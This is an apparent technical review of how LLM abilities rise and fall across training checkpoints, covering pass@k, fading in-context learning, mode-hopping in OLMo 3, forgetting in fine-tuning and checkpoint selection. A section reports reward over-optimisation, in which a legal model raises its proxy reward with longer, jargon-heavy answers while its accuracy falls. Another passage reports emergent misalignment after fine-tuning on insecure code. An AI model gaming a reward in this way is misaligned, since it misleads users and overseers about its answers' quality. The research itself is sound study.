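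pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance that a single answer is correct. Pooling many answers makes the score steadier, but it also changes what the score measures. If p falls from 40% to 20%, the model has become half as reliable, yet pass@16 falls only from 99.97% to 97.2%. The measure suits a developer who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem at all. It can hide a decline that users would notice.

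Wang and colleagues judged the methods by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between training time and score. It equals 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one, and is near 0 if scores move at random. For their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, τ averaged over four mathematics and coding tests was 0.65 with ordinary testing, 0.73 with merging, 0.72 with pass@16 and 0.81 with both merging and pass@16.

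These gains show that the curves rose more consistently, which is of limited use for finding peaks. If an ability really rose and then fell, an accurate method would produce a low τ, and a method that smoothed away the fall would score higher. The results support using merging and repeated sampling to track steady progress, but they don't show whether either method preserves a real peak.

### One checkpoint or an average of several

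Comparing models at a single checkpoint can even give the wrong direction for an effect. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model learns better if it first trains briefly on artificial sequences, such as strings of matching brackets. They compared models with and without this warm-up at the same pretraining steps. One test was BLiMP, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

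Over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, one 500-million-parameter model's BLiMP score averaged 0.28 points lower with the warm-up than without it. Only two of the six checkpoints favoured the warm-up. One of them was the final checkpoint, at step 10,000, where the model scored 2.93 points higher with the warm-up, so anyone who tested only that checkpoint would have reported a sizeable gain.

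Yamaguchi and colleagues made the same comparison for 12 combinations of model size and training data. On BLiMP, the effect at the last checkpoint had a different sign from the average effect in six of them. When they averaged the scores on ten other benchmarks, the signs matched in all 12. Averaging many benchmarks can cancel some of the noise in each, but it can also hide opposite movements in different abilities.

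Part of the disagreement may have another explanation. The weight updates shrank over the last 1,000 steps, so the final checkpoint may really have differed from the earlier ones, and an average over half the run would dilute a real late gain. But noise is still a likely cause, because the effects at the six checkpoints had a standard deviation of 2.02 points.

Averaging scores also helps when choosing between training recipes. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Across an average of 30 tasks, predictions based only on final checkpoints were right 68.9% of the time, and those based on the average scores of several late checkpoints were right 71.3% of the time.

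Averaging scores across checkpoints can flatten a brief peak. If a score rises by 5 points at one checkpoint and then drops back, a five-checkpoint average rises by only 1 point. It therefore helps to plot both the raw scores and the average, and to save checkpoints often enough that a real peak would cover several of them.

### What should count as evidence of a peak

A checkpoint's high score should hold up on fresh questions that played no part in choosing it. Testing on fresh questions removes the selection bias but not the ordinary measurement error. When Hu and Tang used 64 fresh questions to measure the gains of their self-improving systems, the average bias disappeared, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The number of questions a developer needs depends on the size of the peak. If two checkpoints have similar accuracy, but one is right and the other wrong on 10%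 of questions, about 1,000 fresh questions would bring the standard error of the difference in their scores down to 1 point, which is enough to detect a fall of 2 or 3 points but not half a point.

If a peak is real, scores should rise over several checkpoints and then fall over several more. A single high score between two ordinary ones is weak evidence of a peak, even if it holds up on new questions, because it may come from noise in the weights. Checkpoints on both sides of the peak need testing, because scores that rise and then level off also have a highest point, even though the ability hasn't declined.

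Repeating the run with other seeds shows whether the pattern comes from the training recipe or is specific to one run. When Yamaguchi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds, the warm-up's effect on the ten-benchmark average was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while its effect on BLiMP was −0.3, 0.1 and 0.9. Only the effect on the average is consistent enough to be convincing. They could repeat only one configuration, and a company is unlikely to repeat its largest pretraining run just to locate a peak.

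Variation between checkpoints can partly substitute for repeated training runs. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the starting weights in half of them and the data order in the other half. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot over the last checkpoints of one run also tended to vary a lot between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Checkpoint variation can therefore help a developer judge which benchmarks are noisy, but it can't show that a peak would recur at the same step in another run.

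How much evidence a developer needs depends on the decision. A developer choosing one checkpoint from one run may only need to test on fresh questions, because they will use those exact weights. Showing that an ability generally peaks halfway through training also requires repeated runs. Some changes during pretraining are large enough to appear again in these checks, but a difference of a point or two often is not.

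The risk of a false conclusion is greater when a developer compares several abilities. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good at both mathematics and coding, and the errors on the two tests are independent. The highest mathematics score and the highest coding score will fall at different checkpoints nine times out of ten. Noise alone will therefore usually produce different peak steps, so each rise and fall needs its own evidence. The fine-tuning study by Chang and colleagues can't show whether abilities peak at different times, because each run was scored on only one kind of task. After training on mathematics, the final checkpoint may be only slightly worse than the best one at mathematics but much worse at an ability that nobody measured.

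## Abilities that appear and fade during pretraining

A model can gain an ability during pretraining and then lose it while its training loss keeps falling, and some of these changes are far too large to be measurement noise. The best-studied example is in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in the prompt and applies it without any change to its weights. For instance, if a prompt defines a few invented words and then asks about one of them, the model has to use the prompt because it can't have learned the answer in training.

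### In-context learning that disappears

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight images with their labels, then a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could find a match and copy its label. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights instead. Both strategies give the right answer, so we can't tell which one the model uses from good performance in training.

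Two tests distinguished in-context learning from memorising labels. In the first, the sequence shows two characters four times each, one randomly labelled 0 and the other 1. Memorised labels don't help here, so only in-context learning can beat the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, the character in the last image doesn't appear earlier in the sequence, so only memorised labels help.

Accuracy on the first test rose to a peak, then gradually fell. Accuracy on the second slowly improved while the training loss continued to fall, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed the decline. Earlier researchers had used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so they saw only the rise. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

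Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline. The ability lasted longer when the data contained more characters, or when a few characters were common and many were rare. Penalising large weights (L2 regularisation) preserved it until training ended, but the model memorised few or no labels.

In-context learning also faded when the researchers replaced the images with token representations from LLaMA, a family of language models. The task was still labelling, though, and they did not test large language models. They suggest that fading may have gone unreported in such models because natural language has a large vocabulary with many rare words, conditions that delayed fading in their experiments.

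### Two explanations for the fading

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer network, which was small enough to analyse in detail. By the end of training, the model used a hybrid strategy in which it copied the label it had memorised for an image from the labels in the prompt, even if that label was paired with the wrong image there. The model was not relying on memory alone, because it did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt.

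Swapping labels showed which strategy was dominant. Suppose character A always has label 24 in training and character B always has 25, but a test prompt pairs A with 25 and B with 24. When the model then has to label another A, in-context learning gives 25 and the hybrid strategy gives 24. During training, the model's answers shifted from the in-context label to the hybrid one.

Both strategies use the network's second layer to find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output. They compete for the first layer because each needs it to process labels differently. At first, that layer links each label to the image before it, and later it processes the label on its own. To check this, the researchers combined parts of different checkpoints. Giving earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training hardly changed their behaviour, except very early in training. When the researchers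 fixed the first layer at one checkpoint, behaviour stopped changing from then on.

The sharing also seems to help in-context learning to appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly once the researchers supplied the finished second layer from an ordinary run, where the hybrid had also been developing. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and capture it in a small mathematical model whose loss has this form:

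loss = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α · C

Here E₁ is the error of the in-context strategy, E₂ is the error of the hybrid, C is a penalty for having both at once, and μ and α are positive constants. Training ends with the hybrid because a perfect hybrid (E₂ = 0) removes the first term, while perfect in-context learning (E₁ = 0) still leaves a loss of μE₂. In-context learning comes first because it has fewer numbers to learn.

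If μ is zero, the hybrid loses its advantage and the faster strategy stays. This suggested an experiment in which the researchers made the matching image in the prompt identical to the one the model had to label, instead of a different drawing of the same character. That change makes in-context matching easier, and in-context learning then persisted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one like those from 2023.

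Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't depend on layers at all. In their experiments, a model can either memorise the tasks in its training data or learn a general solution that also works on new tasks. The general solution is simpler, but memorising fits the training data better. They describe the balance after N training steps as

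η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

where ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising, ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity, and γ and α are constants fitted to the data (this α is unrelated to the one above). The model mostly uses the general solution while η is negative and mostly memorises once it is positive. Early in training the complexity penalty dominates, but the advantage in loss keeps adding up. Setting η to zero gives the step at which the model switches:

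N* = (ΔC / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity penalty would make the switch come four times as late. A wider variety of tasks makes memorising more complex and so delays the switch. After the researchers fitted three constants to 11 training runs, the formula predicted the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 on a linear regression task.

Both explanations imply that in-context learning will last if it does as well on the training data as the alternative, because that means μ = 0 in one model and ΔL = 0 in the other. They differ on why in-context learning appears. Simplicity alone doesn't explain why the two-layer network got stuck when in-context learning was the only strategy that worked. But Wurgaft and colleagues' formula applies only once a model has both strategies available, so it may describe when the model switches strategies, while the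 shared layers may explain how in-context learning starts.

Neither explanation gives a simple rule about model size. In the 2023 experiments, widening the representations that pass between layers slowed the fading, but Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers instead and found more memorising. Large language models also have many more than two possible strategies, so it is hard to know how well either explanation applies to them.

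### Sudden swings in OLMo 3 and Apertus

The clearest evidence that abilities appear and fade in large language models during pretraining comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They tested pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They designed each question so that a model following a shallow pattern instead of doing the task would give a particular wrong answer.

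In one test, the model sees 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by the problem 68 − 62. It answers 33 if it continues the pattern and 6 if it does the subtraction. In another, the prompt contains film reviews with reversed labels, so positive reviews are marked "Negative" and negative ones "Positive". The model then has to label a new review the same way. A third test uses variants of a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 cents is the tempting answer.

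On the arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The test has 494 questions, so sampling error is only about 2 points. Wen and colleagues call these swings "mode-hopping" and also found them on other tests and in Apertus. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 more often stayed with the shallow pattern. It scored close to 0% throughout pretraining on a letter-counting test where all the examples had the same answer.

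Wen and colleagues checked several less interesting explanations:

- **Noisy evaluation.** Scores on ten ordinary datasets, including maths word problems and general knowledge questions, stayed stable across the same checkpoints. Most of the special tests also compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead of grading free text, so a checkpoint couldn't fail just because it formatted its answer badly.
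- **Choice of metric.** Accuracy can exaggerate a small change. If the probability of the right answer slips from 51% to 49% on every question, accuracy can drop from 100% to 0%. But the swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, which would barely move in that case.
- **Optimisation jitter.** A model's behaviour might bounce around from one training step to the next. The researchers restored the training program's internal state at a checkpoint and trained for one more step, with several batch sizes and learning rates. The answer probabilities hardly changed. This rules out large step-to-step jumps, though not a gradual change over the many steps between checkpoints.

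They also merged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints. On the tests with successive answers, merging made the swings smaller but did not remove them.

The checkpoint that scored 0% could probably still subtract, since scores on ordinary maths problems were stable, but it had switched to continuing the pattern when the prompt contained one. The swing is therefore closer to a change in propensity than in capability. A user with such a prompt would still get wrong answers, and the standard benchmarks would not reveal the problem.

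Some of the other swings need more cautious interpretation. One test lists about 90 biographical facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him, then asks further questions that require the model to have recognised him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the larger OLMo 3 model named him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the further questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The test has only five questions for each historical figure. Sampling 200 answers to each question makes the measurement precise, but a change on a single question can still move the score by 20 points.

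The tests also don't all favour the same checkpoints. Across OLMo 3 checkpoints, the correlation between scores on two sets of film reviews with flipped labels was only 0.43, and the correlation between scores on sentiment and topic labels was near zero. Even so, Wen and colleagues found one intermediate checkpoint that scored well on most of the tests. After post-training, it also did better than the final checkpoint on two measures.

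### The same insecure code, different effects

Fine-tuning a model on code with security holes can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of pretraining checkpoints on the same insecure code and measured how much probability each then assigned to misaligned answers on unrelated topics.

The fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the run. Two safety researchers who tried this on different checkpoints of the same model could reach opposite conclusions. Where the effect is close to zero, noise could change its sign, so the reversals are less striking than they look. The study also measured the probability the model gave to set answer choices, which may not match what it would write in a conversation.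 But if the result holds up, a developer who tests how one checkpoint responds to harmful fine-tuning learns less about neighbouring checkpoints than one might expect.

### Does competition for capacity cause the swings?

Wen and colleagues conjecture that general mechanisms compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training. The data in each stretch of pretraining may determine which kind dominates. This resembles the competition in the small transformers, but nobody has traced such competition inside OLMo 3 the way Singh and colleagues did in their two-layer network.

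Two findings fit the conjecture. Larger models did the real task more often, although they still swung on harder tests. The researchers could also steer the arithmetic score by choosing the data. They continued pretraining the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 from an intermediate checkpoint on three selections of its pretraining data. With a random selection, the score kept swinging. The model settled on pattern-matching when trained on data that had encouraged it in the original run, and on doing the sums when trained on data that had encouraged that instead. This is good evidence that data matters, but it comes from a small experiment on one test and doesn't show that limited capacity is the reason for the swings.

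Other work suggests that some forgetting doesn't depend on the order of the training data. Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with a different random start and data order each time. They tracked predictions of one million tokens in held-out text. The overall loss fell smoothly, but some tokens became much harder to predict partway through. Of 269 tokens that the model had forgotten badly at some point but predicted very well by the end, 92% showed a sudden worsening and a later recovery.

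A token's curve was also similar from run to run, typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Each run had its own data order, so a particular batch of text can't explain a dip that all five share. Chang, Tu and Bergen conclude that such dips reflect the stage of learning the model has reached.

Both explanations could be right. The token curves are smoothed and show slow changes in a small model, while OLMo 3 swung between neighbouring checkpoints. Repeating the OLMo 3 run with the data in a different order could help settle this. If the data causes the swings, they should appear at different checkpoints. But that would mean training a 32-billion-parameter model on trillions of tokens again.

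### Questions that a 65-billion-parameter model stopped answering correctly

In *LLM360 K2*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) published benchmark results for 120 checkpoints of K2 Diamond, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose almost in a straight line. Its score on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, fluctuated a lot, and the final checkpoint scored 10 points below the best one. Some of that gap arises because the best score is the highest of 120 fluctuating scores. For example, the model correctly wrote a function for the area of a regular polygon at checkpoints 11 and 351, but failed at checkpoint 360, the last one.

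Even the steady rise in maths hid some declines. Liu and colleagues divided the checkpoints into six groups of 20, in order, and counted how many in each group answered a given question correctly. Here are four of the seven questions they list as "disappearing abilities":

| GSM8K question | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying $10 for each orange eaten | 0 | 6 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
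| Throwing a javelin at a dragon | 2 | 3 | 6 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Counting children in a park | 4 | 12 | 17 | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| A week's wages minus spending | 2 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

In the first question, a man eats two-fifths of 60 oranges and pays $10 for each, so he pays $240. All 20 checkpoints in the third group got this right, but only one in the last group did. In one quoted wrong answer, the model calculates two-fifths of 60 as 48 and answers $480.

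The last question may not show a decline. It asks how much a man has left if he earns $30 a day for an entire week and spends $100. The model began to count a working week as five days instead of seven, which is wrong according to the answer key. Liu and colleagues point out that five days is a defensible reading and may reflect better knowledge of how people work.

A fall from 20 correct answers to one is hard to explain by chance, but a single question tests only a narrow ability. The researchers picked these seven questions out of 1,319 because performance on them had declined, so the table can't show how often this happens. They describe the findings as preliminary and found no clear pattern in the mistakes.

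### How common lasting decline is

Scores on whole benchmarks can also fall during pretraining. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight sizes of Pythia, an older family of open models, at eight points in training. They used 12 multiple-choice tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse than smaller ones. Performance clearly declined over training on five tasks, and may have declined on three more in the largest model or models. On the first five, larger models also got worse faster.

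These tasks tend to penalize a model for something it has learned well. In one, the model must end a famous quotation with a different word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". The better a model knows the original, the more likely it is to write "fonder". Another of the five, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a common misconception than to the truth. A model may pick up such misconceptions as it learns what people usually write.

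The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, was at first among the best at repeating a sentence without correcting the mistakes in it, but got worse as training went on. None of the smaller models showed this decline, so a developer couldn't have used them to predict it. Michaelov and Bergen report that another study, of models with up to 52 billion parameters, found broadly similar patterns at comparable sizes.

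A decline partway through training can also be temporary. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a task that requires choosing between two names. For example, the next word in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Accuracy fell below chance early in training and then recovered, both between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Over those steps, the loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68. A developer who stopped at the low point might have thought the model would stay bad at the task.

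Steady improvement is much more common on standard benchmarks. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examines checkpoints of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Across 74 multiple-choice tasks, perplexity strongly predicted how well the models learned from examples in the prompt, whatever their size. Perplexity normally falls during pretraining, so performance on such tasks should usually rise, though a strong overall relationship still allows exceptions.

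*ZGCM-1* (2026) tested 54 pretraining checkpoints, up to 4.19 trillion tokens. Scores on every tracked benchmark were higher at the end than at the start, although some improved much faster than others. The paper averaged five checkpoints at each end, so a single lucky score can't explain the gains. But the first five checkpoints were trained on at most 70 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total, so a score could have peaked later, dropped several points and still finished well above that early level.

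Nobody has measured how often abilities decline across a representative sample of tasks. The evidence suggests that lasting decline during pretraining is uncommon on standard benchmarks and more common on tasks where a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. Researchers found most of the known cases by looking for them, so the overall rate can't be inferred from Pythia, where 5 to 8 of 12 tasks declined. Standard benchmarks could understate how often abilities decline, because developers mostly track skills they expect to improve.

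## Abilities lost during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training data usually covers far fewer subjects than pretraining data, so the later stages of training can damage abilities that a model already had. This can happen in three main ways. A model can forget skills that the new data doesn't use. It can overfit a small dataset by going over it too many times. In reinforcement learning, it can get better at earning an imperfect reward while getting worse at the task the reward is supposed to measure.

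### Skills missing from the new data

Fine-tuning may change some weights that also support another skill. That skill may then get worse, and the new data will not correct the damage. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models for four business tasks and tested each model on all four. Training on one task lowered the average score on every other task, by 0.05 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score on the trained task rose by 0.32 to 0.66 in three cases and barely rose in the fourth, where the original model was already good.

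Skills lost during fine-tuning can also come back during reinforcement learning. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair machine-learning software. They first fine-tuned it on examples of successful repairs, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, fell from 69.3% to 61.3%. Reinforcement learning on repairs of varied difficulty then raised the score to 71.3%. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of 300 real software issues, the score fell from 24.3% to 18.3% after fine-tuning and rose to 33.0% after reinforcement learning. The model is unlikely to have learned competitive programming from scratch by repairing bugs, so it had probably kept most of that skill during fine-tuning but become worse at using it.

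### Too many passes over a small dataset

O'Neill and colleagues also trained models for one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, while scores on the trained task held steady or improved.

Fine-tuning can damage general instruction-following, as measured by IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys simple instructions such as a word limit. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78. After fine-tuning on customer support, one of the tasks, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and task.

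Training on 10,000 different examples instead of repeating the same 5,000, for the same total amount of training, lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. But instruction-following still got worse between one and four epochs in 10 of 12 runs with larger datasets, so fresh examples may prevent overfitting without preventing forgetting.

Each number of epochs in these results was a separate run, not a checkpoint from one long run. In each run, the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, shrank towards the end. In one test, O'Neill and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant for eight epochs. The validation loss was almost the same, but the model scored 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 when the learning rate shrank. This test covered only one model and one task, but it suggests that a checkpoint saved after two epochs of an eight-epoch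 run, when updates are still large, could be worse than a model from a complete two-epoch run. A developer who finds that a long run has damaged an ability may do better to train again for less time than to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Rewards that stop tracking the task

Developers often can't directly measure what they want, so they train on a proxy, such as a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The model being trained can then learn to produce whatever raises the proxy score, whether or not it makes the answers better.

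*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. With so few questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 5 points. Much stronger evidence comes from the end of training, when the answers to 141 of 320 held-out questions had gone from right to wrong and only 4 had gone from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

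An influential early attempt to describe this pattern mathematically was *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Its experiments used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, so the researchers could measure the true reward as well as the proxy. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the true reward with the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting model, a measure of how much the model's distribution of answers has changed. The constants a and b depend on things like the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data used to train it. To find the peak, take the derivative and set it to zero:

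R′(d) = a − b log d − b = 0

log d = a/b − 1

d = exp(a/b − 1)

When b is positive, the second derivative, −b/d, is negative, so this is a maximum. Increasing a moves the peak further from the starting model. With b = 1, the true reward peaks at d = 1.65 if a = 1.5, and at d = 2.72 if a = 2.

Suppose that two abilities followed these two curves in the same training run:

| Distance from starting model (d) | Ability with a = 2 | Ability with a = 1.5 |
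|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 2.47 | 1.65 (peak) |
| 2.72 | 2.72 (peak) | 1.36 |

A developer who stopped at the first ability's peak would leave the second 0.29 below its best value, a shortfall of about 18%. This example is only illustrative, because the formula describes a single overall reward rather than separate abilities. The formula also gives the peak as a distance rather than a training step, and distance usually grows during training, but not at a constant rate.

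The exact shape of the curve is uncertain too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d.

More preference data lets a developer train further before the proxy becomes unreliable, though the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

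√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence from the starting model (d² in the notation above). Once K exceeds log M, moving further away brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 12%. Their experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training it further, so the result may not carry over exactly to checkpoints.

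An imperfect reward doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them correctly, so it does no harm. The paper also describes research on choosing among sampled answers, in which true quality could improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. The legal model's accuracy was already falling between the first two checkpoints tested, so developers can't count on early improvement.

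### Maths problems solved only at earlier checkpoints

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, looked at individual problems instead of overall scores. During reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 76.7% of the problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, at one or more checkpoints, but only 30% at the final checkpoint. They call this loss of previously solved problems temporal forgetting, and measure it as the share of problems solved at an earlier checkpoint but not at the last. Across six other training runs and five benchmarks, that share ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%.

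These figures compare many attempts with one, so they exaggerate the loss. Suppose a run has eight checkpoints, the number saved in each of those six runs, and the model's ability never changes. It can never solve 21.5% of the problems, and at each checkpoint it has an independent 38.2% chance of solving each of the others. Then

share solved at the final checkpoint = 0.785 × 0.382 = 30%

share solved at least once = 0.785 × (1 − 0.618⁸) = 77%

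Having many attempts could therefore explain the whole gap in principle. The 56.1-point figure is even less convincing because it comes from GPQA, where each question has four options and the final model scored 25.3%, about what it would get by guessing. Guessing at eight checkpoints would give the right answer at least once on 90% of questions, which would count as 65 points of temporal forgetting.

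Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This removes the randomness of sampling, but a small change in the weights can still alter one early token and, with it, the rest of a long solution. Each checkpoint therefore makes something close to a fresh attempt at the problem.

One comparison in the paper involves only two attempts. For 13 published models, the researchers measured the share of questions that the original model answered correctly and the fine-tuned version got wrong. Averaged over three benchmarks, this share ranged from 6.1% to 16.0%. One model, OpenR1-7B, improved from 42.5% to 56.6% on a set of olympiad problems, even though 9.2% of the questions went from right to wrong. Some of these reversals will also be due to luck, but luck can explain far fewer of them than it could with eight attempts.

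The best evidence that checkpoints differ comes from the method the researchers propose, temporal sampling. Instead of taking every answer from the final checkpoint, it takes turns among several recent ones. With 64 answers and eight checkpoints, each checkpoint supplies eight. Pass@k, the chance that at least one answer is correct, then becomes

1 − (1 − r₁)^k₁ × (1 − r₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − rₜ)^kₜ

where t is the number of checkpoints, rⱼ is the chance that checkpoint j solves the problem in one attempt, and kⱼ is the number of answers taken from it. If the final checkpoint can't solve a problem at all, 64 attempts won't help. If one of the earlier checkpoints solves it 20% of the time, that checkpoint's eight attempts have an 83% chance of including a correct answer.

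Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using a 7-billion-parameter model and 64 attempts each, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference in results. Temporal sampling solved at least 19 percentage points more problems on AIME 2024, 13 more on AMC (another mathematics competition) and 4 more on AIME 2025. However, each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems and 4 points is about one. The gains also don't prove that abilities steadily faded, because temporal sampling would help even if the chance of solving each problem moved up and down at random between checkpoints.

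A user can benefit from a single correct answer among 64 only if they have some way to recognise it. Taking the most common answer avoids this problem, and temporal sampling did better here too, with an accuracy of over 21% on AIME 2024 compared with 13% for the final checkpoint alone. However, the developer has to store and run several models. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights greatly reduces the storage needed, and temporal sampling still helped when the researchers tried this.

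### A self-trained model that collapsed

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own attempts at programming problems, rewarding each program that worked. In one run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the training task stayed the same.

Here the reward itself collapsed, so a developer could have seen it happening. In the over-optimisation described by the 2022 formula, the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lin interprets the collapse as a result of training narrowing the model's answers to a few brittle patterns. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not prevent it.

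The 200-step run used only one random seed. In 20-step runs repeated with five seeds, the success rate peaked at 34% on average and ended at 17%. The gap between peak and final rates was almost the same with GRPO, a training algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same problem. Part of the gap must come from picking the highest of up to 20 noisy scores. The noise seems to have been considerable, because when Lin restarted training from step 150 of the long run, a checkpoint described as collapsed, the first score was 41%.

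Lin also tested whether the results extended to C++. Models trained on C++ problems finished with an average success rate of 16.6% over three seeds. Lin reports the same collapse, but the published comparison gives only final scores, so it doesn't show how far the success rate fell from its peak.

After ten successive 20-step runs of training on Python, four models averaged 9% on Python problems and 21% on C++ problems. One of them solved only 0.9% of the Python problems but 22.3% of the C++ ones. The models could still program, so the collapse seems to have mainly affected Python. Lin gives no C++ score for the original model, so it is unclear whether C++ ability had changed. A developer who monitored only C++ could easily have missed the collapse in Python.

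### Late decline on easy, hard and mixed tasks

Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on easy repairs, hard repairs and a mixture that became harder in stages. They set the difficulty by how many separate blocks of code they altered. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest validation score on repairs at the run's target difficulty.

| Training tasks | Altered blocks per task | Selected checkpoint | Later in the run |
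|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–5 | Step 150 | Score declined during 50 extra steps |
| Hard | 30–34 | Step 400 | Score dropped sharply |
| Mixed | 1–5, then 10–12, then 30–34 | Step 72 of the hard stage, after 244 earlier steps | Score declined |

All three runs got worse when training went on too long, so keeping the final checkpoints would probably have been a mistake. Overfitting is a likely cause, since the training tasks came from only 40 code repositories. Each step used 10 tasks, and by the selected checkpoint the model had worked on each repository about 38 times in the easy run and 100 times in the hard one.

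The selected steps don't show that easy repairs peak earlier than hard ones within a single run. The three runs had different training tasks and validation scores, and the easy and hard runs also started from different fine-tuned models. Comparing the two peaks directly would require testing every checkpoint of one run on both easy and hard repairs.

Choosing the best checkpoint for bug repair also didn't protect other abilities. The model from the easy run solved 17.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 24.3% for the original model. The initial fine-tuning may have caused much of that loss, but selecting checkpoints only by bug repair could not have revealed it at either stage.

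## Choosing a checkpoint for further training

Developers often choose a checkpoint to train further rather than to release. They fine-tune the checkpoint kept from pretraining, and often use the one kept from fine-tuning for reinforcement learning. In these cases, they need the checkpoint that will be best after the next stage, which may not be the one that scores highest now. Two checkpoints with the same average score can respond very differently to the same further training.

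### Why the average success rate isn't enough

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all problems in a set. Pass@1 is therefore the average success rate. With larger k, pass@k can show differences between checkpoints that don't appear in pass@1.

Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.30. With ten attempts, the first model's pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, but the second model's is still 0.30.

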